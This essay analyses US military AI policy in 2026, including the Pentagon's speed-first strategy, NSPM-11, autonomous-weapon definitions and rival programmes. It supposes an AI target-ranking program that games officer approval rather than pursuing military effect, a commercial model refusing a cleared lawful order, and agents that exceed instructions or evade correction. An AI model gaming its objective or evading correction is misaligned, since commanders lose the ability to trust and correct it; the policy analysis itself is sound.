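# Military deployment of AI before alignment and reliability are established

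## Alignment, reliability and the military systems at issue

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told senior Pentagon leaders and commanders in his department's AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since 2025. In AI research, alignment means roughly how far an AI system pursues what the people it works for actually want. Hegseth's statement raises the question of whether governments should put AI into weapons and command systems before anyone has shown that it does what commanders intend and does so dependably. The answer depends largely on the use, since "military AI" covers everything from a program that drafts leave forms to one that picks out buildings to bomb.

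### Five kinds of military use

Office and planning assistants are the most ordinary kind of military AI system at issue. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the platform offers generative models (programs that produce text, code or images on request) to the department's 3 million personnel. A clerk might use it to summarise a regulation, and a logistics officer might use it to draft a supply plan.

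In intelligence analysis, software sorts through more video, signals and reports than people could look at. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Those projects' work includes processing surveillance, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

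Target nomination and battle management are closer to the use of force. Software for these tasks proposes what to strike and with which weapon, and tracks friendly forces. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence feeds and supports targeting. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme in March 2026. The Department of War's Agent Network project is to build AI agents (models that carry out tasks of many steps) for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Software of this kind is a decision-support system as long as a human decides whether to act on what it finds, ranks or recommends.

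An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Russia's V2U drone is the usual example, but how autonomous it is remains unclear. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from route planning to strike by itself, and that Russia is closest, but later they write that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. In October 2026 the acting US Secretary of the Army told the Army to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires, meaning artillery and missiles, by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

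The last kind of system is used for nuclear warning and command. For example, a program might check satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch and give the officers on duty an estimate of whether an attack is under way. None of the seven lead projects in the public text of Hegseth's strategy concerns nuclear forces, but the strategy also has a classified annex.

A critical system is one whose failure can kill people, lose a battle, or start or widen a war. Autonomous weapons and nuclear warning systems are always critical, target nomination nearly always, intelligence analysis often, and office work seldom. The same model can be used for several of these tasks. If a model that misreads one document in a hundred summarises travel rules, an error wastes somebody's afternoon. If the same model checks whether each of a thousand buildings on a target list is still a barracks, about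 ten entries will be wrong, and one of them may be a school. Whether a system is critical therefore depends on its use, so assessing the model alone does little to establish whether it is reliable enough. The use can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If an analyst pastes an intelligence report into the office assistant and sends the summary to a targeting cell, the assistant becomes part of a critical system.

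### Alignment and four terms close to it

Alignment, stated more exactly, is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its legitimate principals intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Principals are the people on whose behalf the system acts. In an army that means the chain of command, and "legitimate" rules out the hacker who has taken over the console. Hegseth used the word without defining it. There is no definition of it either in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the order with which President Trump set AI policy for the national security agencies in June. Section 6 of that order does contain definitions of four terms that people easily confuse with alignment. Take a program that looks for enemy artillery in drone video:

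- Reliability is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The program finds guns at the rate its buyers specified, with the camera, terrain and weather they specified.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance when circumstances vary, "including outside intended operating conditions". The program still finds guns after the first snow, or after the enemy has hung nets over them. Engineers call such a gap between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use a distribution shift.
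- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. When staff set the program to look for rocket launchers before towed guns, its search changes accordingly.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor how a system operates and what comes of it, and to correct it. Staff can see what the program flags, strike out a wrong entry and shut the program down.

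Of the four, steerability is closest to alignment. Steerability concerns the objectives people give a system, whereas alignment concerns what they meant by those objectives and what they would have wanted in cases they did not specify. A perfectly steerable system will still pursue a badly written objective. Controllability is the last safeguard when the others have failed, and it requires someone to monitor the system. KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although some of the projects were at an early stage.

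A military AI system can be reliable but misaligned. Suppose that engineers train a target-ranking program by rewarding it whenever officers approve one of its nominations. Officers approve familiar targets quickly but hesitate over unfamiliar ones, so training pushes the program towards familiar targets. The program runs without faults in any weather, and its approval rate is very high. But it is optimising for approval, while the commander wanted military effect. This misalignment is hard to see because everyone judges the program by the same score it has learned to maximise.

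The program could instead have the right objective but weak image recognition. It would rank targets by their real military importance but mistake buses for rocket launchers in fog. Such a program is aligned but unreliable. This failure can kill people just as misalignment can, but the remedy is different. Testers can count errors of this sort, and a commander can forbid the program's use in fog.

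A model that refuses a lawful order is harder to classify. An officer asks a commercial model to help plan a strike that her legal adviser has cleared, and the model declines because its developer trained it to avoid violence. It has not performed as required, and nobody in the unit can steer it, so it fails two of the White House's terms. Whether it is also misaligned depends on whose intentions count. It is misaligned if only the chain of command is a legitimate principal, but it has behaved as it should if the developer may also set limits.

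US policy favors the chain of command. The Department of War now wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and the White House requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable a system on which troops depend. Hegseth therefore accepts imperfect alignment in general but is strict about obedience to the chain of command. NSPM-11 says the chain of command exists "to accomplish a lawful objective", but a model trained never to decline an order will not decline an unlawful one either, so only the people around it can refuse.

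### Assurance, and why reading the code does not supply it

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. It draws on verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification meets the user's need. If the specification for the target-ranking program was a high approval rate, the program easily passes verification but fails validation, assuming someone carries out validation.

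Assurance is also one of the four pillars of NSPM-11, where the White House uses the term more broadly. Agencies must test the AI they adopt and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable and that it operates within the law. They must also write contracts that stop suppliers from switching it off. The supplier clause guarantees access to the system but gives a commander no evidence that it will pick the right building.

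Much of the work of verifying ordinary software is reading the code. One programmer writes the instructions, and another can follow them and look for mistakes. The Pentagon's rules for AI-assisted software rely on this kind of review, which can work because coding models produce code that people can read. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance that took effect in September 2026 requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified input and put it through the same or similar review as human-written code. Under the guidance, a human must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

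A learned model computes its output as f(x, θ), where x is the input, such as a video frame, f is a fixed recipe of multiplications and other simple operations, and θ is a list of numbers, which runs to billions in a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day). Programmers write f, and training sets θ by repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the outputs on the training examples score well. How the model handles a bus in fog depends on a great many of the numbers in θ, so there is no line of code such as "if it is a bus, do not nominate it" that someone could read and check. Researchers can probe θ, but their methods give only a partial picture, so most evidence about a learned model comes from running it on test cases. Those results don't show how the model will behave in a situation that nobody thought to test.

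### Humans in and on the loop, and the autonomous weapon

If nobody can read the model, having a person check its output seems the natural safeguard. A human in the loop must start each action, while a human on the loop can intervene in actions the system starts. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg, whose reporters saw the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

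Both statements can be true, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future and the official was talking about the present. But the official's promise depends on which decisions count as critical. A person in the loop is also a safeguard only if they check the machine's output, and automation bias, the tendency to accept that output without enough independent checking, makes this less likely.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out the official US definition of an autonomous weapon system and how the department reviews such weapons. The term covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the full definition, which includes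 operator-supervised, or "human on the loop", weapons that a person can override but that need no further input to fire.

Even officers have disagreed about what the directive requires. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's 2022 paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong".

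A newer dispute is over whether software can count as an autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande point out that the official test depends on the human's role, not on hardware, though people still apply it to drones and munitions. They argue that a program that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs weapons can also select and engage targets, so it should count as an autonomous weapon and come under the directive. This seems right for software that completes the sequence without a person. But they would also include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader. That would cover tools that only rank targets for a human to consider, and perhaps an office assistant whose summary reached the targeting cell. Tan (2026) takes a milder position, stated in his title, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*,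 and thinks nobody can agree on what the term means. The outcome matters in practice because the White House ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026, and software that falls outside the definition also falls outside the reviews that go with it.

### Speed first, assurance first, or conditions by use

Few people would object to a clerk using GenAI.mil. The disagreement is over critical systems and what to do while evidence of their alignment and reliability is missing.

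The speed-first policy rests on the claim that delay is more dangerous than fielding AI whose alignment is unproven. An essay on defence purchasing from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that when the United States had an uncontested technological lead, the worst outcomes in buying weapons were overspending or moving faster than the forces could absorb, but the worst outcome now is falling behind. Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The essay also warns that the reforms will fail if they undermine testing. NSPM-11 similarly favours speed but keeps its pillar on assurance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a turn from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first", which is a fair account of its emphasis.

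The assurance-first position holds that a critical use must wait until specified evidence of alignment and reliability exists. Its supporters think the department, under Hegseth's strategy, no longer checks whether its systems work. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* says the department now measures success by how fast the technology spreads and no longer by "reliability or performance". This is partly right. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on deployment velocity and cycle time, but he also ordered measures of mission impact and tied future funding to them. However, the strategy sets no level of performance that a critical system must reach before anyone may field it.

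The remaining position is to set conditions by use, making them stricter where errors would do more harm and be harder to reverse. The Pentagon already does something like this for defences against drones. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Hegseth told officials to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and a service may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use case unless a material change creates new risk. The limit on repeat reviews fits the definition of assurance well, since old evidence carries over only as long as the use stays the same. The memorandum covers much equipment that contains no AI, such as passive sensors. For a learned model, the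 hard part is the initial decision, when an official has to judge from a limited set of tests whether the risk is low.

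## What the American speed-first policy says

Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment is on the fourth page of the six-page strategy memorandum that the Department of War issued on 9 January 2026. The department issued two companion memoranda the same day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's alert to contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). On 12 January Hegseth presented the programme in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. Later in the year the White House and the Navy adopted the speed-first policy in their own orders, with differing degrees of caution.

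### The memorandum of 9 January

Hegseth's premise is that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future". He draws seven expectations from it, and the sentence on alignment falls under the first, "Speed Wins". It begins "We must accept that", and in it Hegseth tells commanders how to weigh two risks without explaining how anyone had weighed them. The sentences on either side are about speed. In the one before, he tells the department to treat "cycle time and adoption rates" as decisive, and in the one after, he orders the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the AI programme, to measure how fast its projects deploy.

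Under the next heading, "AI Model Parity", Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* calls this a requirement to adopt frontier models within 30 days. Hegseth's wording is slightly looser, since deployment only has to be possible in that time and a commander could still wait. But he set no minimum period or standard for testing a new model, and a two-month evaluation would overrun the target by a month. The commentary argues that rushing evaluation to meet the deadline defeats the purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has established how it fails, and then work around it. This should also worry officials who put speed first, since a model gives troops no advantage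 if they avoid using it.

Under "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth wants to "eliminate blockers to" data sharing, authorizations to operate (the security approvals that software needs before it runs on a military network), "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This could mean that he wants to remove obstacles to testing, so that tests start sooner and finish faster. But the phrase "other policies that inhibit" suggests that he counts testing and certification among the obstacles. His speech did not settle which he meant. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him as saying that barriers to these same activities "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

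Under the policy, a monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in statute, so assurance requirements are protected only where they are law. Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, so the board seems able to waive the weapon reviews it requires, although Hegseth did not mention the directive. The department's six responsible-AI tenets of 2021 have even less force. KJZZ reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review of military AI projects, pointed out that they are only a memo, not a department instruction.

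The department considers both usage and mission impact when it decides on future funding, and the CDAO must rank projects by speed and impact. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their budgets. Hegseth did not ask for error rates or a count of how often people overrule a system. He ordered the CDAO to benchmark only one aspect of a model's behaviour, its "objectivity". A measure of mission impact could capture mistakes, since a strike on the wrong building achieves nothing useful, but he left the measure's design to the CDAO.

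He gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The clause makes the law, rather than the supplier's terms, the limit on use. A company that considers its model too unreliable for some task can then warn the Pentagon but cannot forbid the task. Anthropic tried to forbid the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons before it and the Pentagon fell out. Google's agreement for classified work is an example of the new kind of contract and allows any lawful government purpose, according to tportal's *Pao dogovor Pentagona i kompanija*, which relays a report by The Information.

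Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" were to demonstrate the new tempo:

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Combat units and technology companies find, test and scale new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster simulation that feeds into development and operations |
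| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replacing static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Frontier models for all three million personnel, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A playbook for putting AI agents into office work |

The list ranges from office software to the kill chain, and Hegseth applied the same speed metrics and six-month deadline to all of it. He did not ask for more evidence from Agent Network than from GenAI.mil, even though an error in Agent Network can kill people.

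### What "imperfect alignment" can mean

Hegseth did not define imperfect alignment, so its meaning has to be inferred from the rest of the text. The phrase is a poor fit for the political leanings and refusals that AI companies train into their models, because he tells commanders to accept imperfect alignment but won't tolerate those faults. Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" he banned models with ideological "tuning" and asked for models without suppliers' usage limits, and in the speech he said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." The phrase could refer to these leanings and refusals only if "alignment" meant the companies' safety training itself, so that an imperfectly aligned model was one with too little of it. Hegseth doesn't use the word that way anywhere else in the memorandum.

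Hegseth may have used "imperfect alignment" as a loose name for ordinary unreliability, and this reading has the most support. He wants "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement", with feedback from operators within days and frequent updates, and he describes frontier models as "smarter and more robust every day". Someone who expects mistakes and plans to fix them quickly would write like this. The policy is also most reasonable on this reading, at least where users notice mistakes and can undo them. If a planning tool books two convoys onto the same road, a logistics officer can report the mistake and the next version can avoid it. But if a targeting tool misidentifies a building and the military strikes it, a later update can't undo the harm to the people inside.

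Little besides the word itself suggests that Hegseth meant the phrase as AI researchers would most naturally read it, as describing a system that pursues goals its principals did not intend. He ordered the development of AI agents, for which this concern is greatest because they act over many steps, but he wrote nothing about agents that exceed their instructions or evade correction. He made no exception for them either, so an officer who applied the sentence literally would accept that risk too, whether or not Hegseth had thought of it.

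In a paragraph about tempo, "imperfect alignment" could also mean incomplete coordination between offices and plans. The memorandum uses "aligned" and "aligns" once each, both times to refer to agreement between policies, as when Hegseth orders that all existing AI guidance be brought into line with his directives. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes the phrase to be about AI systems, as most readers have, and that is the natural assumption in a strategy for AI. Still, the sentence is weak evidence that the department examined the alignment problem and decided to accept it.

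### Accepting some risk, or deploying regardless

Whatever the phrase means, the comparison in the sentence can support a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that for some uses, the expected harm from delay is greater than the expected harm from misaligned behaviour, so it is right to field a system for those uses despite known or suspected faults. Armies have always done this with equipment. The strong claim is that delay is worse for every use, whatever the evidence on alignment. Anyone who believes the strong claim has no reason to measure the expected harm from misaligned behaviour before deploying, because no result could change the decision.

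Hegseth's sentence has no qualifiers or exceptions, so on its face it makes the strong claim. His orders are closer to the weak claim. Statutory requirements still apply, the board has to decide on waivers, uses must be lawful, and the memorandum does not require commanders to field systems that have failed their tests. But to apply the weak claim, a commander has to know which uses qualify. That requires someone to estimate M(u) and decide how large is too large, and Hegseth did neither.

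Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, came closer to the strong claim in May. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that the question about AI-enabled warfare was "not whether it works, but rather how it can be scaled". As evidence, he cited Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, in which he said the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. He gave no figure for how many of those were the right targets. His figures for speed also vary. In one passage he said the software cut targeting from days to seconds, and in another from weeks to hours.

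### The targeting doctrine of April

The revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg's reporters saw is more cautious than the January memorandum, but its new chapter on the future goes further on autonomy. According to NDTV, the chapter says the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. The doctrine also tells forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and it leaves commanders responsible for priorities, effects and compliance with the law of war whatever tool they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide any. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came out of a multi-year process, so the drafters can hardly have written all of it in response to Hegseth.

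The Pentagon has said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and it also told Bloomberg that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". Earlier on the day of the report, Stanley had announced new AI agents for commanders and promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Stanley's promise covers more than the "critical" decisions, but it is vaguer about what the human does, because an officer who writes the rules and then only watches the machine apply them also exercises judgment.

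### NSPM-11 and the policy it replaced

Until President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, national policy was based on a series of documents that put responsibility alongside speed or ahead of it. In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles: its AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant that people could detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that showed it, which is closer to the alignment problem than anything in Hegseth's memorandum. The tenets of 2021 grew out of those principles. The department's 2023 strategy, *DOD Data Analytics AI Adoption Strategy*, referred to realising the promise of AI "responsibly and rapidly", in that order. The full title of President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum, NSM-25, as given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, lists three aims: leadership in AI,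 its use for national security, and its "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness".

Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new order justifies this by saying that the Biden memorandum burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the new order keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment. For critical systems, the review matters more than the language because someone had to examine the evidence while they could still refuse deployment.

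NSPM-11 tempers the January text. Hegseth listed testing among the blockers, whereas the White House made "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" an obligation for agencies. Trump also ordered research into reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, and a plan for computing facilities that should include a test range for national security AI. He gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods and a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. The order refers to removing "unnecessary" barriers, which implies that some are necessary. Overall, it makes the weak claim that the United States should accelerate, but with conditions.

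These conditions are weaker than they appear, however. Under the assurance pillar, AI must be "designed to be" reliable and controllable, and it is much easier to document what a designer intended than how a system behaves. The testing obligation is firmer and covers reliability, along with security concerns such as confidentiality and availability, but it does not mention robustness, steerability or controllability. An agent that performs its specified task well but is hard to correct once it goes wrong could therefore pass the tests. New procurement processes for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models were due on the same day as the test methods, and nothing in the order requires the methods to be ready before the models are onboarded.

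In other respects Trump reinforced Hegseth's memorandum. He told agencies to make frontier models broadly available "without delay", and extended the push for speed from the Pentagon to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Hegseth had asked for contract language allowing unrestricted use, and Trump added a penalty. Under NSPM-11, agencies must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, which include the ban on a supplier's power to disable a system. Waivers last at most a year. A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault in a deployed model may still report it and propose a fix, but may not materially change the model without the government's knowledge and approval.

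Reactions to the order depended on which parts readers emphasised. EPIC, a privacy organisation, dismisses the order's assurances about constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco, writing for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomes the instructions to update military AI policy and recruit technical talent. Rocco's optimism depends largely on what the agencies write under those instructions, including the new version of Directive 3000.09, which was due by 3 September.

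### The Navy strategy and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Navy followed the January memorandum more closely than the White House's order. In July it published a seven-page strategy for what it calls weaponising data and AI, signed by Acting Secretary Hung Cao. The Decoder reports that the strategy repeats Hegseth's comparison of risks almost unchanged, in a passage on the "Wartime Approach" where the Navy commits to judging risks as if the country were already at war. Its main performance measure is again speed. According to GovCIO's *Navy CTO*, the Navy will track "mean time to effect", the time it takes to turn new data into a result on the battlefield.

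The strategy also changes who decides and when. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that an AI War Council, due by the end of December 2026, will "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on data sharing, classification and AI deployment. This saves time in a crisis, but the council must approve the looser rules before it knows which models the fleet will have or how they have been failing. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) adds that the service will "push risk determinations to the lowest level". A ship's officers know their mission better than Washington does, but they are unlikely to know much about how language models fail. The Navy wants to double its qualified data and AI specialists, but only by the end of fiscal year 2029, almost three years after the council is due. Meanwhile, it plans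 to run language models and agents aboard ships that have lost communications, where nobody ashore could monitor or correct them.

On 30 September Hegseth applied the same thinking to drones and robots when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Project Agincourt, a small team that reports to him, will prepare the command. It will also test "warfighting acquisition", which puts operators, engineers and companies together and moves purchasing decisions closer to front-line units. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the department will use realistic exercises "and, when possible, combat" to test autonomous systems and decide which to expand. Combat is the most realistic test, and it exposes distribution shift that a test range would miss. But it produces evidence only after the weapon could have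 hit the wrong people, and the assurance-first position requires that evidence before deployment.

The command does not exist yet. National Law Review describes it as a concept that the president could establish under existing law, although its commander would need Senate confirmation and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, writes instead that a new combatant command requires statutory authorization. She obtained a memo of 30 November with the schedule:

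- by 4 December, guidance to the joint force and directions to the services on career fields for robotics
- by 31 December, talks with Congress about the command's authorities
- by 7 January 2027, a nominee for commander
- by 1 October 2027, initial operational capability

The memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns how the command will test what it buys. According to National Law Review, a Senate committee's bill for a similar command would give it operational test authority. The organisation whose purpose is to field the systems would then also be responsible for testing them.

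### Adoption and the July demonstrations

GenAI.mil has been a success by Hegseth's measure, which is usage. It passed one million unique users within two months of its launch, as MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reported in February, and Stanley gave a figure of 1.2 million in May. In September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said 1.7 million people had used it, about half a million of whom used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Mazol's total was probably out of date, since it was lower than that weekly count and Stanley had already given the same number by early July (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

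Some published comparisons exaggerate the growth. The Decoder reported that the platform grew from 80,000 users at its launch to 1.5 million daily users in June. But Mazol's figure of 80,000 counted everyone in the department who used any generative AI when the second Trump administration began, and his estimate of daily use in September is a third of The Decoder's figure for June. Even the correct numbers mostly measure office work, and they show that people find the tools convenient, though those people may still miss many mistakes. Stanley said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", but his reason was a shortage of computing capacity. He wanted models "fit for purpose" mainly so that they would cost less to run.

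Less is publicly known about the projects closer to combat. Hegseth had ordered initial demonstrations by prospective users within six months, or by 9 July. War on the Rocks reports that the department missed the deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status, though some information is public about at least three of the seven. GenAI.mil was already in daily use. In June, according to ExecutiveGov, the department announced that Agent Network would scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders. Swarm Forge staged a live test in January, in which troops in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks, and the Potomac Officers Club reports that a second event was scheduled for June. But the January test was an early trial, and the Agent Network announcement was not a demonstration. The missed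 deadline matters for assurance as well as speed, because the January memorandum did not otherwise require intended users to show a project working.

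## The argument from military competition

Hegseth ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment, and the only reason he gave was that military AI is a race. The best case for his ranking turns on what rivals will do while the United States waits. It has four premises:

1. Rivals, above all China, are fielding military AI.
2. A military that fields it earlier gains an advantage that matters in war.
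3. Assurance causes much of the delay, so cutting it back would bring fielding forward by a useful amount of time.
4. The harm from imperfect alignment is smaller than the harm from falling behind, or easier to repair.

If all four premises are true, the United States should field AI before anyone has shown that it is aligned and reliable. The argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, if testing causes little of the delay, skipping it saves little time, however much progress China has made.

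Hegseth comes close to asserting all four. In the Department of War memorandum, he writes of an "AI arms race", counts testing among the blockers and wants updates to reach troops "faster than the enemy can adapt". He names no rival in the public text. He also thinks the United States is ahead, since he tells the department to "build on its lead over our adversaries". He is therefore predicting that the country would fall behind if it slowed down, not claiming that it already has.

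The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a Harvard student debate in which the team defending current policy put the fourth premise more bluntly. They argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. The organisers assigned the sides, so the speakers may not believe this. Their opponents replied that winning a race is not a strategy and that speed alone does not produce security.

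Scholars who study the Chinese military defend part of the argument. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue that China's quick prototyping should push Washington to reform how it buys weapons. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by CSET researchers, calls on Washington to prototype "with greater urgency". But both works call for responsible adoption, and the article adds that important work remains on reliability before commanders can trust these systems. The researchers support the premises about China and the value of speed without concluding that assurance can wait.

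### What China and Russia have fielded

China's leaders describe military modernisation in three overlapping phases: mechanisation (modern machinery), informatisation (networks and data) and "intelligentisation" (using AI to automate operations and support decisions). According to *China's AI Arsenal*, Beijing believes that whichever military is better at developing and adopting AI will gain a major advantage in future wars. In October 2024, a group of Chinese military theorists wrote that swarms of unmanned systems would become the main way of fighting, according to The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*.

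There is much more evidence of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants than of what it has. Probasco and her colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to help commanders choose targets, tools to predict political unrest from news and social media, and a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that they were for experiments. None was for a major weapons system. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the requests led to anything that worked.

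Contracts are better evidence than requests, because a contractor has agreed to build what was requested, though it may still fail to deliver. One request, which Bresnick told The Wall Street Journal read like a "fever dream", was for a mobile unit that would beam deepfake videos onto buildings by laser and blast people with sound from an unmanned vehicle. CSET found 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years, and the contracts went to 1,560 organisations.

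Chinese state television has also released footage of Swarm 1, a truck that launches up to 48 drones, and said that several trucks could launch a swarm of 200. Armed robot "wolves" appeared in a Chinese parade in September 2025, but the parade didn't show how much they can do by themselves.

There is less evidence of fielding. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, says that the PLA is investing in and fielding automated detection and tracking from satellites in low orbit. This would matter greatly to American ships, although "automated" does not necessarily mean that the system uses a learned model. International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (November 2026) reports that Chinese fighter pilots now train with simulated unmanned wingmen,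 so they are preparing for aircraft that may not have reached their units.

A report by two US House committees says that the PLA uses the Chinese language models DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the committees cite procurement records in which the military sought servers able to run those models. These records are good evidence that the PLA intended to use the models, but weaker evidence that it does. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's view that Chinese language-model developers narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024. But according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, Pentagon analysts also judged that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities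 it would need for intelligentised warfare.

Russia is using the V2U drone in Ukraine, though it is unclear how autonomous the drone is. Russia has announced fewer ambitions for military AI than China has, but unlike China, it is fighting a war in which it can test new systems.

The first premise is true if it means that rivals are spending heavily, experimenting widely and fielding some systems. Nobody has shown publicly that China has fielded anything comparable to Maven, though proponents of the speed-first argument often assume that it has.

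### Whether being early brings an advantage

The best evidence for the second premise comes from Ukraine, where jamming is making it harder for soldiers to steer drones by radio. A drone that can recognise its target may still finish the attack after the link fails, while one that depends on its pilot is useless. The side that fields such autonomous drones first can hit targets that its enemy cannot. Analysts including Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that this lesson has strengthened the PLA's interest in drones that carry out orders on their own.

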